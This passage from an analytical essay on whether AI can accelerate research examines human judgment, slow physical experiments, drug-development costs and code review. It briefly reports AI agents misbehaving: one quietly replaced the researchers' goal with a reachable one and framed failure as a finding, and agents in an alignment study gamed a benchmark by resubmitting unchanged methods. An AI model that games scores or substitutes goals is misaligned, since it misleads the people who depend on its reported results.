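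| Deciding what a result is worth | Deciding whether the drug justifies a clinical trial | People | Mostly that the goal belongs to people |

Choosing a research problem involves both predictions and preferences. An AI model could learn to predict whether a disease is likely to prove treatable, but whether a charity should spend its money on blindness or malaria depends on what its board wants. Even if a model could predict the board's decision almost perfectly, the board could still decide differently, and its decision would be the one that counted. The value of a result also depends on preferences, such as which side effects patients would accept in return for better sight.

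Leaving a decision to people need not slow research much. Suppose a board takes two weeks to choose a project, and the research takes another 98 weeks. If AI did the research 100 times as fast, the whole project would take just under three weeks, with the board's choice taking two thirds of that time. Projects would still go 34 times as fast as before. If the board chose ten projects in the same two weeks, they would go 85 times as fast. Human control of goals becomes a serious bottleneck if a project has to keep going back to people for decisions, or once everything else is already extremely fast.

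### The case for a lasting weak link

Charles Jones remarks that people must still decide which matrix to invert. His remark describes present practice, and it doesn't distinguish the ability to make that choice from the right to make it. Working out which matrix would settle a question is a prediction, so it is a matter of ability. Jones expects growth to accelerate greatly once automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, so he doesn't treat them as permanent.

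Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, give judgment a more detailed role. They define it as the ability to see what actual and possible states of the world signify, both practically and normatively. It includes guessing at causes, drawing analogies and weighing objectives that conflict. In their model, a team of scientists has to get through four stages to make a discovery, and productivity is the product of the productivities of the stages:

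$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A\,S} = P_{\text{question}} \times P_{\text{idea}} \times P_{\text{design}} \times P_{\text{test}}$$

*A* is again the stock of ideas, and *S* is the number of scientists. The running example is a search for a drug that binds to a faulty protein.

The first stage identifies a question. In this example, no known drug binds to the protein. AI can help by finding patterns that people would miss. In one study that Agrawal and colleagues describe, an algorithm altered mug shots to look more like those of defendants whom judges release before trial. People then compared each pair of pictures and named what had changed. They found two features, one of which, the fullness of the face, a researcher would hardly have thought to look for. But such an algorithm may produce a long list of anomalies, and somebody has to choose the few worth studying.

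In the second stage, the team combines existing ideas into a new one, such as a family of molecules that might work. With *A* existing ideas there are 2^*A* − 1 possible combinations, so 30 ideas give more than a billion. In the model, the team can search only about 0.69 × *A* of them, which is 21 combinations for 30 ideas. The team needs judgment to choose which 21 to search and then to recognise a good one.

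The third stage turns the idea into specific molecules to test. *P*-design is the chance that a proposed molecule passes its test, so a team needs 1/*P*-design tests on average to find one that passes. AI has helped most at this stage. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says AI helps when there are too many combinations to try, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data. Judgment still matters if objectives conflict, as when the most effective molecule isn't the safest. The fourth stage is the test, and *P*-test is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. People also have to judge whether an effect is large enough to matter in practice.

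Because the stages multiply, a tenfold improvement in design raises output per scientist tenfold, even if nothing else changes. This result depends on the model's assumption that finding questions and ideas takes no labour. Suppose one design in 100 passes its test and each scientist runs ten tests a year. The team then needs ten scientists to produce one passing design a year. If AI raises the pass rate to one in ten, one scientist can produce the same output. But if finding questions and ideas kept two more people busy full time, the team would shrink from 12 people to three. Output per person would then rise fourfold, and no improvement in design or testing could raise it more than sixfold.

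Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that human judgment will remain indispensable. They expect good judgment across the full range of scientific tasks to stay hard for AI for perhaps ten years, but don't rule out that AI will eventually match it. Progress on one of their own examples, the ARC puzzles, suggests that ten years may be too long an estimate. The solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, which they regard as typical of the guesswork that science requires. The best general AI models scored about 9% on these puzzles in early 2024, and a specialised system reached 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder version from 2025, scores rose from the low single digits to 54.2% by January 2026, compared with 60% for individual people.

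### An open question without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgment more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model expects. An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

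The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the problems began when the first results came in. The agent studying personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but it tried one, got some encouraging results and stopped after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches to detecting shifted data and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap". If one approach in ten works, six approaches will all fail 53% of the time even when every test is perfect,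 and tests as small as these could also miss an approach that works.

An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that human graders later identified, but it listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up the $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

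These are mainly failures of ability, since people had already chosen the problem and the agents knew what standard the papers had to meet. The change of topic in the second paper is only partly a failure of ability, because the researchers wanted a detector and the agent replaced their goal with one it could reach. An owner who delegates a goal has to worry about this kind of substitution as well as incompetence.

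Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had spent months on their own answers. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, which may have encouraged them to present failure as a finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They had also asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. But nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, so even specialists had trouble predicting which parts of research would be too hard for the agents.

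### The same model with a score to raise

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a study where it could measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), it searched for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception or flattering the user. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from several benchmarks and tried again. They could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

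For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, not counting the chips, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

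The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 scored methods per problem. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 independent ideas will be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about 1.0. The AI could then win even if its average idea were one and a half standard deviations worse than a person's. This is only a rough guide, because the agents built on one another's work and so their ideas weren't independent. But trying many options can evidently make up for a good deal of poor prediction.

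Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas gave no detectable advantage. This is some evidence that people no longer need to choose the approach to problems like these. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because every run began with a literature review.

People had already done much of the other work that calls for judgment. They had decided which behaviours were bad, built or selected benchmarks for them, and ruled out methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. These agents therefore had a clear objective, in Hassabis's terms, while the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Both studies used the same AI model, so this probably explains much of the difference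 in results, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

A later experiment by Chen and colleagues was closer to commercial work. They asked a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and raised the Opus model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Here too, people chose the ten behaviours and the audit.

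### Research interns

Daily work falls somewhere between these experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

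By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* treats this as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. That seems right, because an agent that spends eight hours going in the wrong direction still adds a full day to the count.

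Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took, or how many corrected a mistake and how many changed the goal. One person could in principle keep 36 agents busy if each six-hour task needs ten minutes of help, but only six if each needs an hour.

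Finding enough worthwhile tasks may be harder than supervising them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a researcher who gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people could make good use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. The article concludes that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. The limit on supervision applies only while AI needs a person to hand out tasks. But the article also argues that many copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, and letting AI assign the tasks wouldn't fix that.

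Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. This fits the claim that people still make the important choices, but it is weak evidence, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, which is the Baumol effect measured in time.

### Choosing well or trying more

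One reply to all this is that predicting what will work is a prediction problem like any other, so AI can either learn to do it or avoid it by trying more options. Whether trying more is good enough depends mainly on what a trial costs. Let *c* be the cost of a trial, *k* the cost of choosing it carefully, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chances of success without and with careful choice. The average cost of a success is *c*/*p*₀ without careful choice and (*c* + *k*)/*p*₁ with it, so choosing carefully is cheaper if

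$$c > \frac{k}{p_1/p_0 - 1}$$

The success rates in the next table are invented. If nobody selects which trials to run, one in 100 succeeds. If a researcher spends a day on each choice, at the $1,200 a day that Chen and colleagues paid, one in ten succeeds. If an AI model makes each choice, for $4, one in 20 succeeds.

| Cost of one trial | Cost per success with no selection | With AI selection | With a researcher's selection |
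| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $1,000 | $280 | $12,100 |
| $100 | $10,000 | $2,080 | $13,000 |
| $4,000 | $400,000 | $80,080 | $52,000 |
| $1 million | $100 million | $20 million | $10 million |

When a trial costs less than $133, the researcher's judgment isn't worth paying for, even if the alternative is no selection. The researcher is a better choice than the AI model only when a trial costs more than about $1,190. But at $1 million a trial, the researcher saves $10 million per success compared with the AI model, even though the model's advice is almost free. Better AI could remove this advantage, but until it does, human judgment is worth most in fields with expensive experiments, however cheap computing is in other fields.

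Trying more options also helps only if people can trust the result of each trial. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. If a benchmark score has random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by testing the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which was possible because people had prepared it in advance.

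The verdict can also be wrong in a way that a second benchmark would not reveal. Agrawal and colleagues mention a project at Meta and Georgia Tech that used 40 million chemistry simulations to screen materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the selected materials would bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had been trying out techniques, not trying to identify new materials conclusively. For research on making AI safe, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about vaguely defined tasks in which people and AI agents miss the same errors. More trials would then produce more results that look convincing without necessarily producing more that are right.

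Making trials easier to run may also influence which problems people choose. Agrawal and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether this narrowing is a sensible move towards problems that AI can solve or a harmful loss of variety. Scientists who use AI may also differ from those who don't in other ways that affect these results.

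The other half of the reply, that AI can learn judgment, is harder to dismiss. Early attempts to write scientific intuition into programs failed because people often can't explain their hunches. Agrawal and colleagues concede that this matters less for systems that learn from examples. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents. But they can't say whether their own reviewer was reliable, because it reviewed only bad papers, and one that rejected everything would have done equally well.

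Learning also requires many outcomes. The agents in the alignment study produced 1,601 methods in runs of at most two days each. A drug company that completes ten large clinical trials a year would need about 160 years to collect that many outcomes, so good choices are hardest to learn from direct experience in the fields where they are worth most. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in AI safety, where some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They propose training models to forecast whether a method will work before anyone tests it, and looking for quick measurements that predict slow outcomes. If judgment learned in cheap experiments carries over to expensive ones, people could lose their advantage in choosing both kinds at about the same time.

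## Physical experiments and waiting time

Even an AI system with perfect judgment about which experiments to run would have to wait for the results. Some experiments are slow because a laboratory lacks equipment or staff, which more money can fix. Others are slow because the process under study is slow. More money doesn't make a tumour grow faster, and a trial has to follow patients for five years to find out how many survive that long.

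### Money, hands and elapsed time

Suppose a laboratory is trying to improve a cancer drug by testing it in mice (the numbers are invented). The molecule has four parts. In each round the laboratory takes the best molecule so far, tests ten versions of one part and keeps the winner. Handling the animals and samples takes 12 weeks of a technician's time, and the tumours then need six weeks to grow. If *R* is the number of rounds, *W* the handling work per round, *n* the number of technicians and *L* the wait, the project takes

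$$T = R\left(\frac{W}{n} + L\right)$$

| Who does the handling | Handling per round | Wait per round | Whole project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One technician | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 72 weeks |
| One robot, no faster than a technician but working day and night | 2.9 weeks | 6 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Twelve technicians | 1 week | 6 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Unlimited staff or robots | none | 6 weeks | 24 weeks |

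Twelve technicians earn no more in total than one would, but no number of them can finish the project in less than 24 weeks.

To go faster, the laboratory would have to run all four rounds at once, but each round starts from the previous round's winner. Without knowing the winners, the laboratory would have to test every combination of versions, which means 10,000 molecules instead of 40. At $2,000 a molecule, the bill would rise from $80,000 to $20 million. With ten parts instead of four, there would be ten billion combinations, too many for any budget.

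If an AI model could predict well enough to narrow the ten versions of each part down to two, only 16 combinations would remain. The laboratory could test them all in one round, with a single six-week wait and fewer mice. The predictions would have to be very good, though. If the two versions kept for each part include the best one 90% of the time, all four best versions are kept only 66% of the time.

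Money can also shorten some clinical trials by paying for more patients. If a trial has to record 100 relapses and 10% of patients relapse each year, it will take about a year with 1,000 patients and about six months with 2,000. The larger trial still can't show in six months whether the benefit lasts five years. A field can run 50 five-year studies side by side and get ten results a year on average, but if each generation of treatments builds on the results of the last, three generations take 15 years.

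### What robots speed up

Robotic laboratories, such as the one that ran GPT-5's experiments, mainly automate manual work. A robot could have done the pipetting in the Robin project, but the cells would still have needed four hours with the drug and the test beads.

Robots can help a lot when the biology is quick. Suppose each round of an experiment takes two hours of handling and four hours of waiting. A person who works office hours completes one round a day, or five a week. A robot that works around the clock, with an AI model choosing each new round immediately, could complete 28 a week, or 5.6 times as many, even though no single step is faster. When a tumour takes six weeks to grow, working through the weekend saves a couple of days at most.

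Any measured gain in speed also depends on when timing starts. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already worked on that system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true. If the group is right, timing the discovery from when Claude became involved would leave out those four years of work.

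### A drug from laboratory to approval

Drug development combines all these limits, and the durations and costs of its stages are well studied. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated both from data for 2000 to 2018. The nonclinical stage covers the work before any human trial. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, in about 50 people on average. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works, in about 235 people, and phase 3 trials test this again in about 630.

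| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per candidate | Candidates that move on | Cost per approved drug, including failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonclinical | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 68.0% | $139 million |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 60.2% | $57 million |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 35.9% | $101 million |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 65.5% | $154 million |
| Regulatory review | 16.2 | $2.6 million | 88.3% | $3 million |
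| Total | 117.1 | $131.8 million | 8.5% | $454 million |

The last column divides the cost of each stage by the chance that a candidate entering it will eventually win approval. For example, only 8.5% of candidates in the nonclinical stage become drugs, so each approved drug has to pay for about 12 of them. (Sertkaya and colleagues give a higher total, $516 million, mostly because they include studies after approval.)

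Suppose AI made the whole nonclinical stage instant and free. This is a generous assumption, because the stage includes more than the search for a molecule. The programme would be 31 months (27%) shorter, and an approved drug would cost 31% less, so the same research budget would pay for 1.44 times as many drugs. Each drug would still spend more than seven years in trials and review, so one that entered phase 1 in October 2026 would typically be approved around the end of 2033.

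Speeding up discovery saves more time if discovery normally takes longer. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts preclinical discovery at five and a half years. With the same trials and review, the whole programme would take almost 13 years, and instant discovery would cut that by 43%.

The financial saving is also larger for a company that has to pay for capital. Money spent at the start of a programme earns nothing for a decade, so Sertkaya and colleagues add a capital cost of 11% a year. With that included, the nonclinical stage makes up 40% of the cost of a drug. However, they estimated nonclinical spending from the ratio of preclinical to clinical costs in an earlier study, so both the 31% and the 40% depend on the accuracy of that ratio.

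### Better candidates instead of faster discovery

AI could also improve drug development by choosing candidates that are more likely to work. The next table uses the same data but excludes capital costs.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Cost per approved drug | Drugs for the same budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.8 | $454 million | 1 |
| Nonclinical stage becomes instant and free | 7.2 | $315 million | 1.44 times |
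| Success rate in phase 2 doubles to 72% | 9.8 | $306 million | 1.49 times |
| Both | 7.2 | $236 million | 1.92 times |
| No candidate ever fails | 9.8 | $132 million | 3.4 times |

Doubling the phase 2 success rate saves slightly more money than eliminating the cost of the nonclinical stage. If candidates never failed, the same budget would pay for 3.4 times as many drugs, even if discovery were no faster. Faster discovery alone can't increase output nearly as much, because most of the money is spent on trials and on candidates that fail.

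Failures can also add time. With 12 candidates running side by side, a company might expect one approval in about ten years. If researchers had to see each candidate fail before they knew what to try next, one approval would take 58 years on average. Instant discovery would cut the 58 years to 27, and doubling the phase 2 success rate would cut them to 32. Real research on a disease falls between the two extremes, since companies run many candidates at once but also learn from one another's failures.

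So far, the evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery is much stronger than the evidence that it finds better candidates. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for a drug to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The work took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that AI platforms may shorten the search for targets and promising molecules by 30 to 70%, while clinical success rates remain broadly the same.

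*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that molecules from companies built around AI passed phase 1 about 80 to 90% of the time, well above the historical average, but passed phase 2 only about 40% of the time, which is close to average. This suggests that AI is good at designing safe molecules with good drug-like properties but hasn't yet improved predictions of which biological targets affect disease in patients. The analysis covered only about sixty molecules, which weren't a random sample.

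At this record's success rates of 85% in phase 1 and 40% in phase 2, the cost per approved drug in the table would fall from $454 million to $372 million, so the same budget would pay for 22% more drugs. About 70% of the saving comes from phase 1. A large improvement in phase 2 would save more, but it requires knowing in advance what will work in people.

### Cheaper screening and more expensive drugs

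In 2012, Jack Scannell and his co-authors pointed out that huge gains in the early stages of drug research hadn't made drugs cheaper to develop. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related molecules at once, had increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could produce in a year perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and the cost of screening molecules against proteins had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell's team called this decline Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with the name spelled backwards.

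A Baumol bottleneck can't explain all of the rise in the cost of a new drug. In the idea production function, making some tasks cheaper never makes research as a whole more expensive. With σ close to 0 and constant wages, the worst outcome is that the cost of a drug hardly falls. Rising wages would push it up, but real wages rose far less than a hundredfold. Something else must have made each new drug harder to find or get approved.

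In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell blames the industry's own success for much of the decline. When the patent on a good drug expires, the drug becomes cheap, and any new drug for the same disease has to beat it. Companies therefore move to diseases where research has been less successful, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Researchers have also given up some productive methods that would horrify people today, including the use of patients as experimental material in the 1950s and 1960s.

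Productivity has recovered modestly since 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled, although many of the new drugs treat rare diseases, so each helps fewer patients. For some of these diseases, researchers can now use genetics to identify the biological fault that makes a patient ill and to build better laboratory models of it. The recovery is therefore some evidence that better prediction helps, at least where the biology is relatively simple.

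### How well laboratory models predict human results

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) treated every test in drug discovery, from a screen in a dish to a trial in mice, as a way of ranking candidates. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and a later, more definitive result, ideally success in patients. They found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a laboratory can screen.

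A simplified calculation helps explain why. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a bell curve and a laboratory picks the candidate with the highest score. The table shows how many candidates the laboratory has to screen for its pick to be equally good on average.

| Correlation between the test and the result in patients | Candidates to screen |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | about 175 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
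| 0.4 | about 23,000 |
| 0.3 | about 17 million |

A laboratory could end up worse off if it bought a robot to screen ten times as many molecules but had to switch to a slightly less realistic test to use it. It might not notice for years, because researchers usually judge a test by whether the molecules it selects pass the next test. A screen in a dish can predict results in mice very well and still be almost useless for predicting results in patients.

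Errors also compound over several stages. Suppose one candidate in about a thousand would work, and each stage passes 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. The ratio of good to bad then improves eightfold at every stage, and after three stages there is about one good candidate for every two bad ones. If each stage passes 20% of the bad ones instead, there are about 16 bad candidates for every good one. (This assumes that the tests make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if they all rely on the same faulty idea about the disease.)

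Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best laboratory models tend to fall out of use because they succeed. A good animal model of high blood pressure leads to good drugs, which leave little reason to look for more. The models still in use are then disproportionately those for diseases that nobody has managed to treat. This is a hypothesis, and the average quality of models over sixty years would be very hard to measure. But it would explain how research could get less productive while nearly every laboratory tool improved.

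AI could help if it learned to predict human results better than the mice do. Scannell doubts that this will happen soon, because the data for poorly treated diseases are bad and companies have little incentive to improve them. A firm can patent a molecule, but once a new disease model has led to a successful early trial, competitors can see which mechanism works and use it for free. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on results from laboratory models that, according to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

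### Computing as an AI company's laboratory

AI research involves very little handling of physical samples, but its experiments still take time and money. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Repeating an old experiment is therefore very cheap, but testing an idea on a model close to today's largest is still expensive. It is unclear how well clever researchers could manage without such tests, because Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict.

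A company can buy more chips as long as it has the capital and electricity. Suppose each experiment occupies 1,000 chips for ten days. With 10,000 chips, the company can run 10 experiments at a time, and with 20,000 it can run 20. But a series of six experiments, each designed using the result of the one before, takes 60 days in both cases. The company may be able to shorten each run by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point, because some calculations need the results of earlier ones.

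Philip Trammell calls this the serial depth of experiments. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he argues that more computing power allows more streams of experiments, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each stream. He also argues that a company could not try everything at once, however many chips it had. Even with one-bit parameters, a ten-trillion-parameter model would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the device needed to store them.

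Coordination sets another limit, since a million AI researchers would still have to divide up the work. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is smaller, the amount of research effort available or the amount that existing tools can put to use at the same time:

$$\text{effective research} = \min(\text{effort available},\ \text{effort usable in parallel})$$

If the number of AI researchers grew tenfold every year while the number that could usefully work together only doubled, after three years there would be a thousand times as many researchers but at most eight times as much effective research.

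Growth after full automation then depends on how fast the usable number of AI researchers grows. If it keeps up with the total supply, the usual growth models still apply. If it grows more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress can still explode, but later. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

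Trammell acknowledges that AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. He expects this to bring a large one-time gain, though the similarity of one model's copies reduces it. He doesn't estimate how large the limit is and says that researchers have barely studied it. He proposes an experiment: give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and see when additional agents start to duplicate one another's work.

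*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related limit from the length of the development cycle. An improvement in AI can speed up the next round of AI research only after developers have built it into a new system. Suppose each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large in the next generation. If a generation takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how much research the company does in between. With a three-month cycle, the limit would be about fivefold. So once there are a great many researchers, faster training and testing could matter more than adding others.

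### Mathematics, software and slower fields

Mathematics has hardly any of these waits. A mathematician or an AI model can start on the next step of a proof as soon as the last one is finished. If AI could speed up all but 1% of the time a project takes, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of 100. The same calculation gives 1.36 for the drug programme, which spends 7.2 of its 9.8 years in trials and review. This gap is why Jones is more hopeful about mathematics.

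Software is nearly as fast when a program can check the result. An AI agent trying to make code run faster can test thousands of versions in a day. But if a company wants to know whether customers will still be using a new feature after a month, each test takes a month. Much of social science has the same split. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* argues that AI can do much of the work of checking published claims against existing information, while replication on new data remains a bottleneck because somebody has to collect the data in the real world.

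Slow fields don't necessarily prevent a rapid acceleration elsewhere. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Trammell's objection about parallel work applies to this model too. Cunningham and colleagues raise a separate concern that AI might become much better at optimising AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other economically valuable work.

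The fast fields could also help the slow ones by producing better simulations. Trammell mentions that an accurate simulator of a factory would let engineers test many improvements in parallel instead of trying them one after another on the production line. A similar simulator for a disease would let drug researchers skip many of their slowest experiments. Its developers would first have to check it against real patients, which could take five years for a claim about five-year survival unless suitable records already existed. If its predictions also held up for new drugs, researchers could choose what to try next without waiting five years for each drug's results.

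## Human review and approval

When an experiment has produced a result, somebody usually has to check the work, and somebody may also have to approve its use. A checker finds out whether the work is correct, for example whether a proof has a gap or a dose calculation uses the right units. An approver decides whether anyone may act on the result, and is responsible if something goes wrong. The same person often does both, but AI affects them differently. An AI system that finds more errors than people do can take over the checking, but however capable it is, it can't give an approval that the law reserves for an official or that an insurer wants a person to sign. The cost comparison in Jones's model doesn't apply to these approvals.

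### A thousand-hour project

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, and people spend 50 of them reviewing the results. If AI made the other 950 hours instant, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 20. The limit changes if AI work takes longer to check, or if people check only some of it:

$$\text{maximum speedup} = \frac{1{,}000}{50 \times k \times f}$$

Here *k* is the time a check takes compared with a check of human work, and *f* is the fraction of cases that people review.

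| Time per check | People review every case | People review half | People review a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as for human work | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| 20% longer | 17 | 33 | 167 |
| Twice as long | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Reviewing only a tenth of the results raises the limit tenfold, but errors in the rest go into use unchecked. Suppose the project produces 100 results, four of them are seriously wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the results they look at. A full review leaves 0.8 errors on average, while a review of ten random results leaves 3.7. For the sample to be as safe as the full review, AI would have to make fewer than 0.9 errors per 100 results instead of four. Choosing which results to review helps, but if an AI checker could pick ten that contained half of the errors, 2.4 errors would still remain, three times as many as after a full review.

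Checking a small sample of results gives poor evidence about rare errors. If 4% of results were wrong, ten random checks would miss every error about two thirds of the time. A reviewer would have to check about 300 random results and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much harm an error would do. In this example, each review takes half an hour and costs $50 at $100 an hour, and 3.2% of reviews catch an error. Reviewing a result is therefore worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $1,600. If AI made a tenth as many errors, the threshold would rise to about $16,000. A mislabelled chart would rarely do that much damage, but a wrong dose easily could.

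### Code review at one company

The best measurements of review come from software. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and colleagues normally review it before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

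| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while about nine times as many received no human review. Reviewers as a group did more checking, but not nearly enough to keep up with the volume. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

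Machines may have taken over much of the checking while people kept approving changes. A reviewer's silence is weak evidence of this, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Towards the end of the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a team reverses only the mistakes it notices, and people were reading less of the code. The researchers say they can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain. They are also cautious about how much of the extra output to credit to AI, because developers chose when to adopt it. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output per developer, which they regard as an upper bound for the industry because this company didn't limit spending on AI tools.

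The study also gives some idea of *k*. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging and drew 9% more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. With 20% more checking, the limit in the thousand-hour project would be 17, compared with 10 if checking doubled. However, these figures measure how much reviewers did, and overloaded reviewers may do less than the work requires.

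In open-source software, the amount of human review depends a lot on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects used in AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. For "fleet operators", who have many agents at work, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without explicit review.

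Many projects have responded with rules. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, keep a person involved and accept responsibility for the result.

### From code to released software

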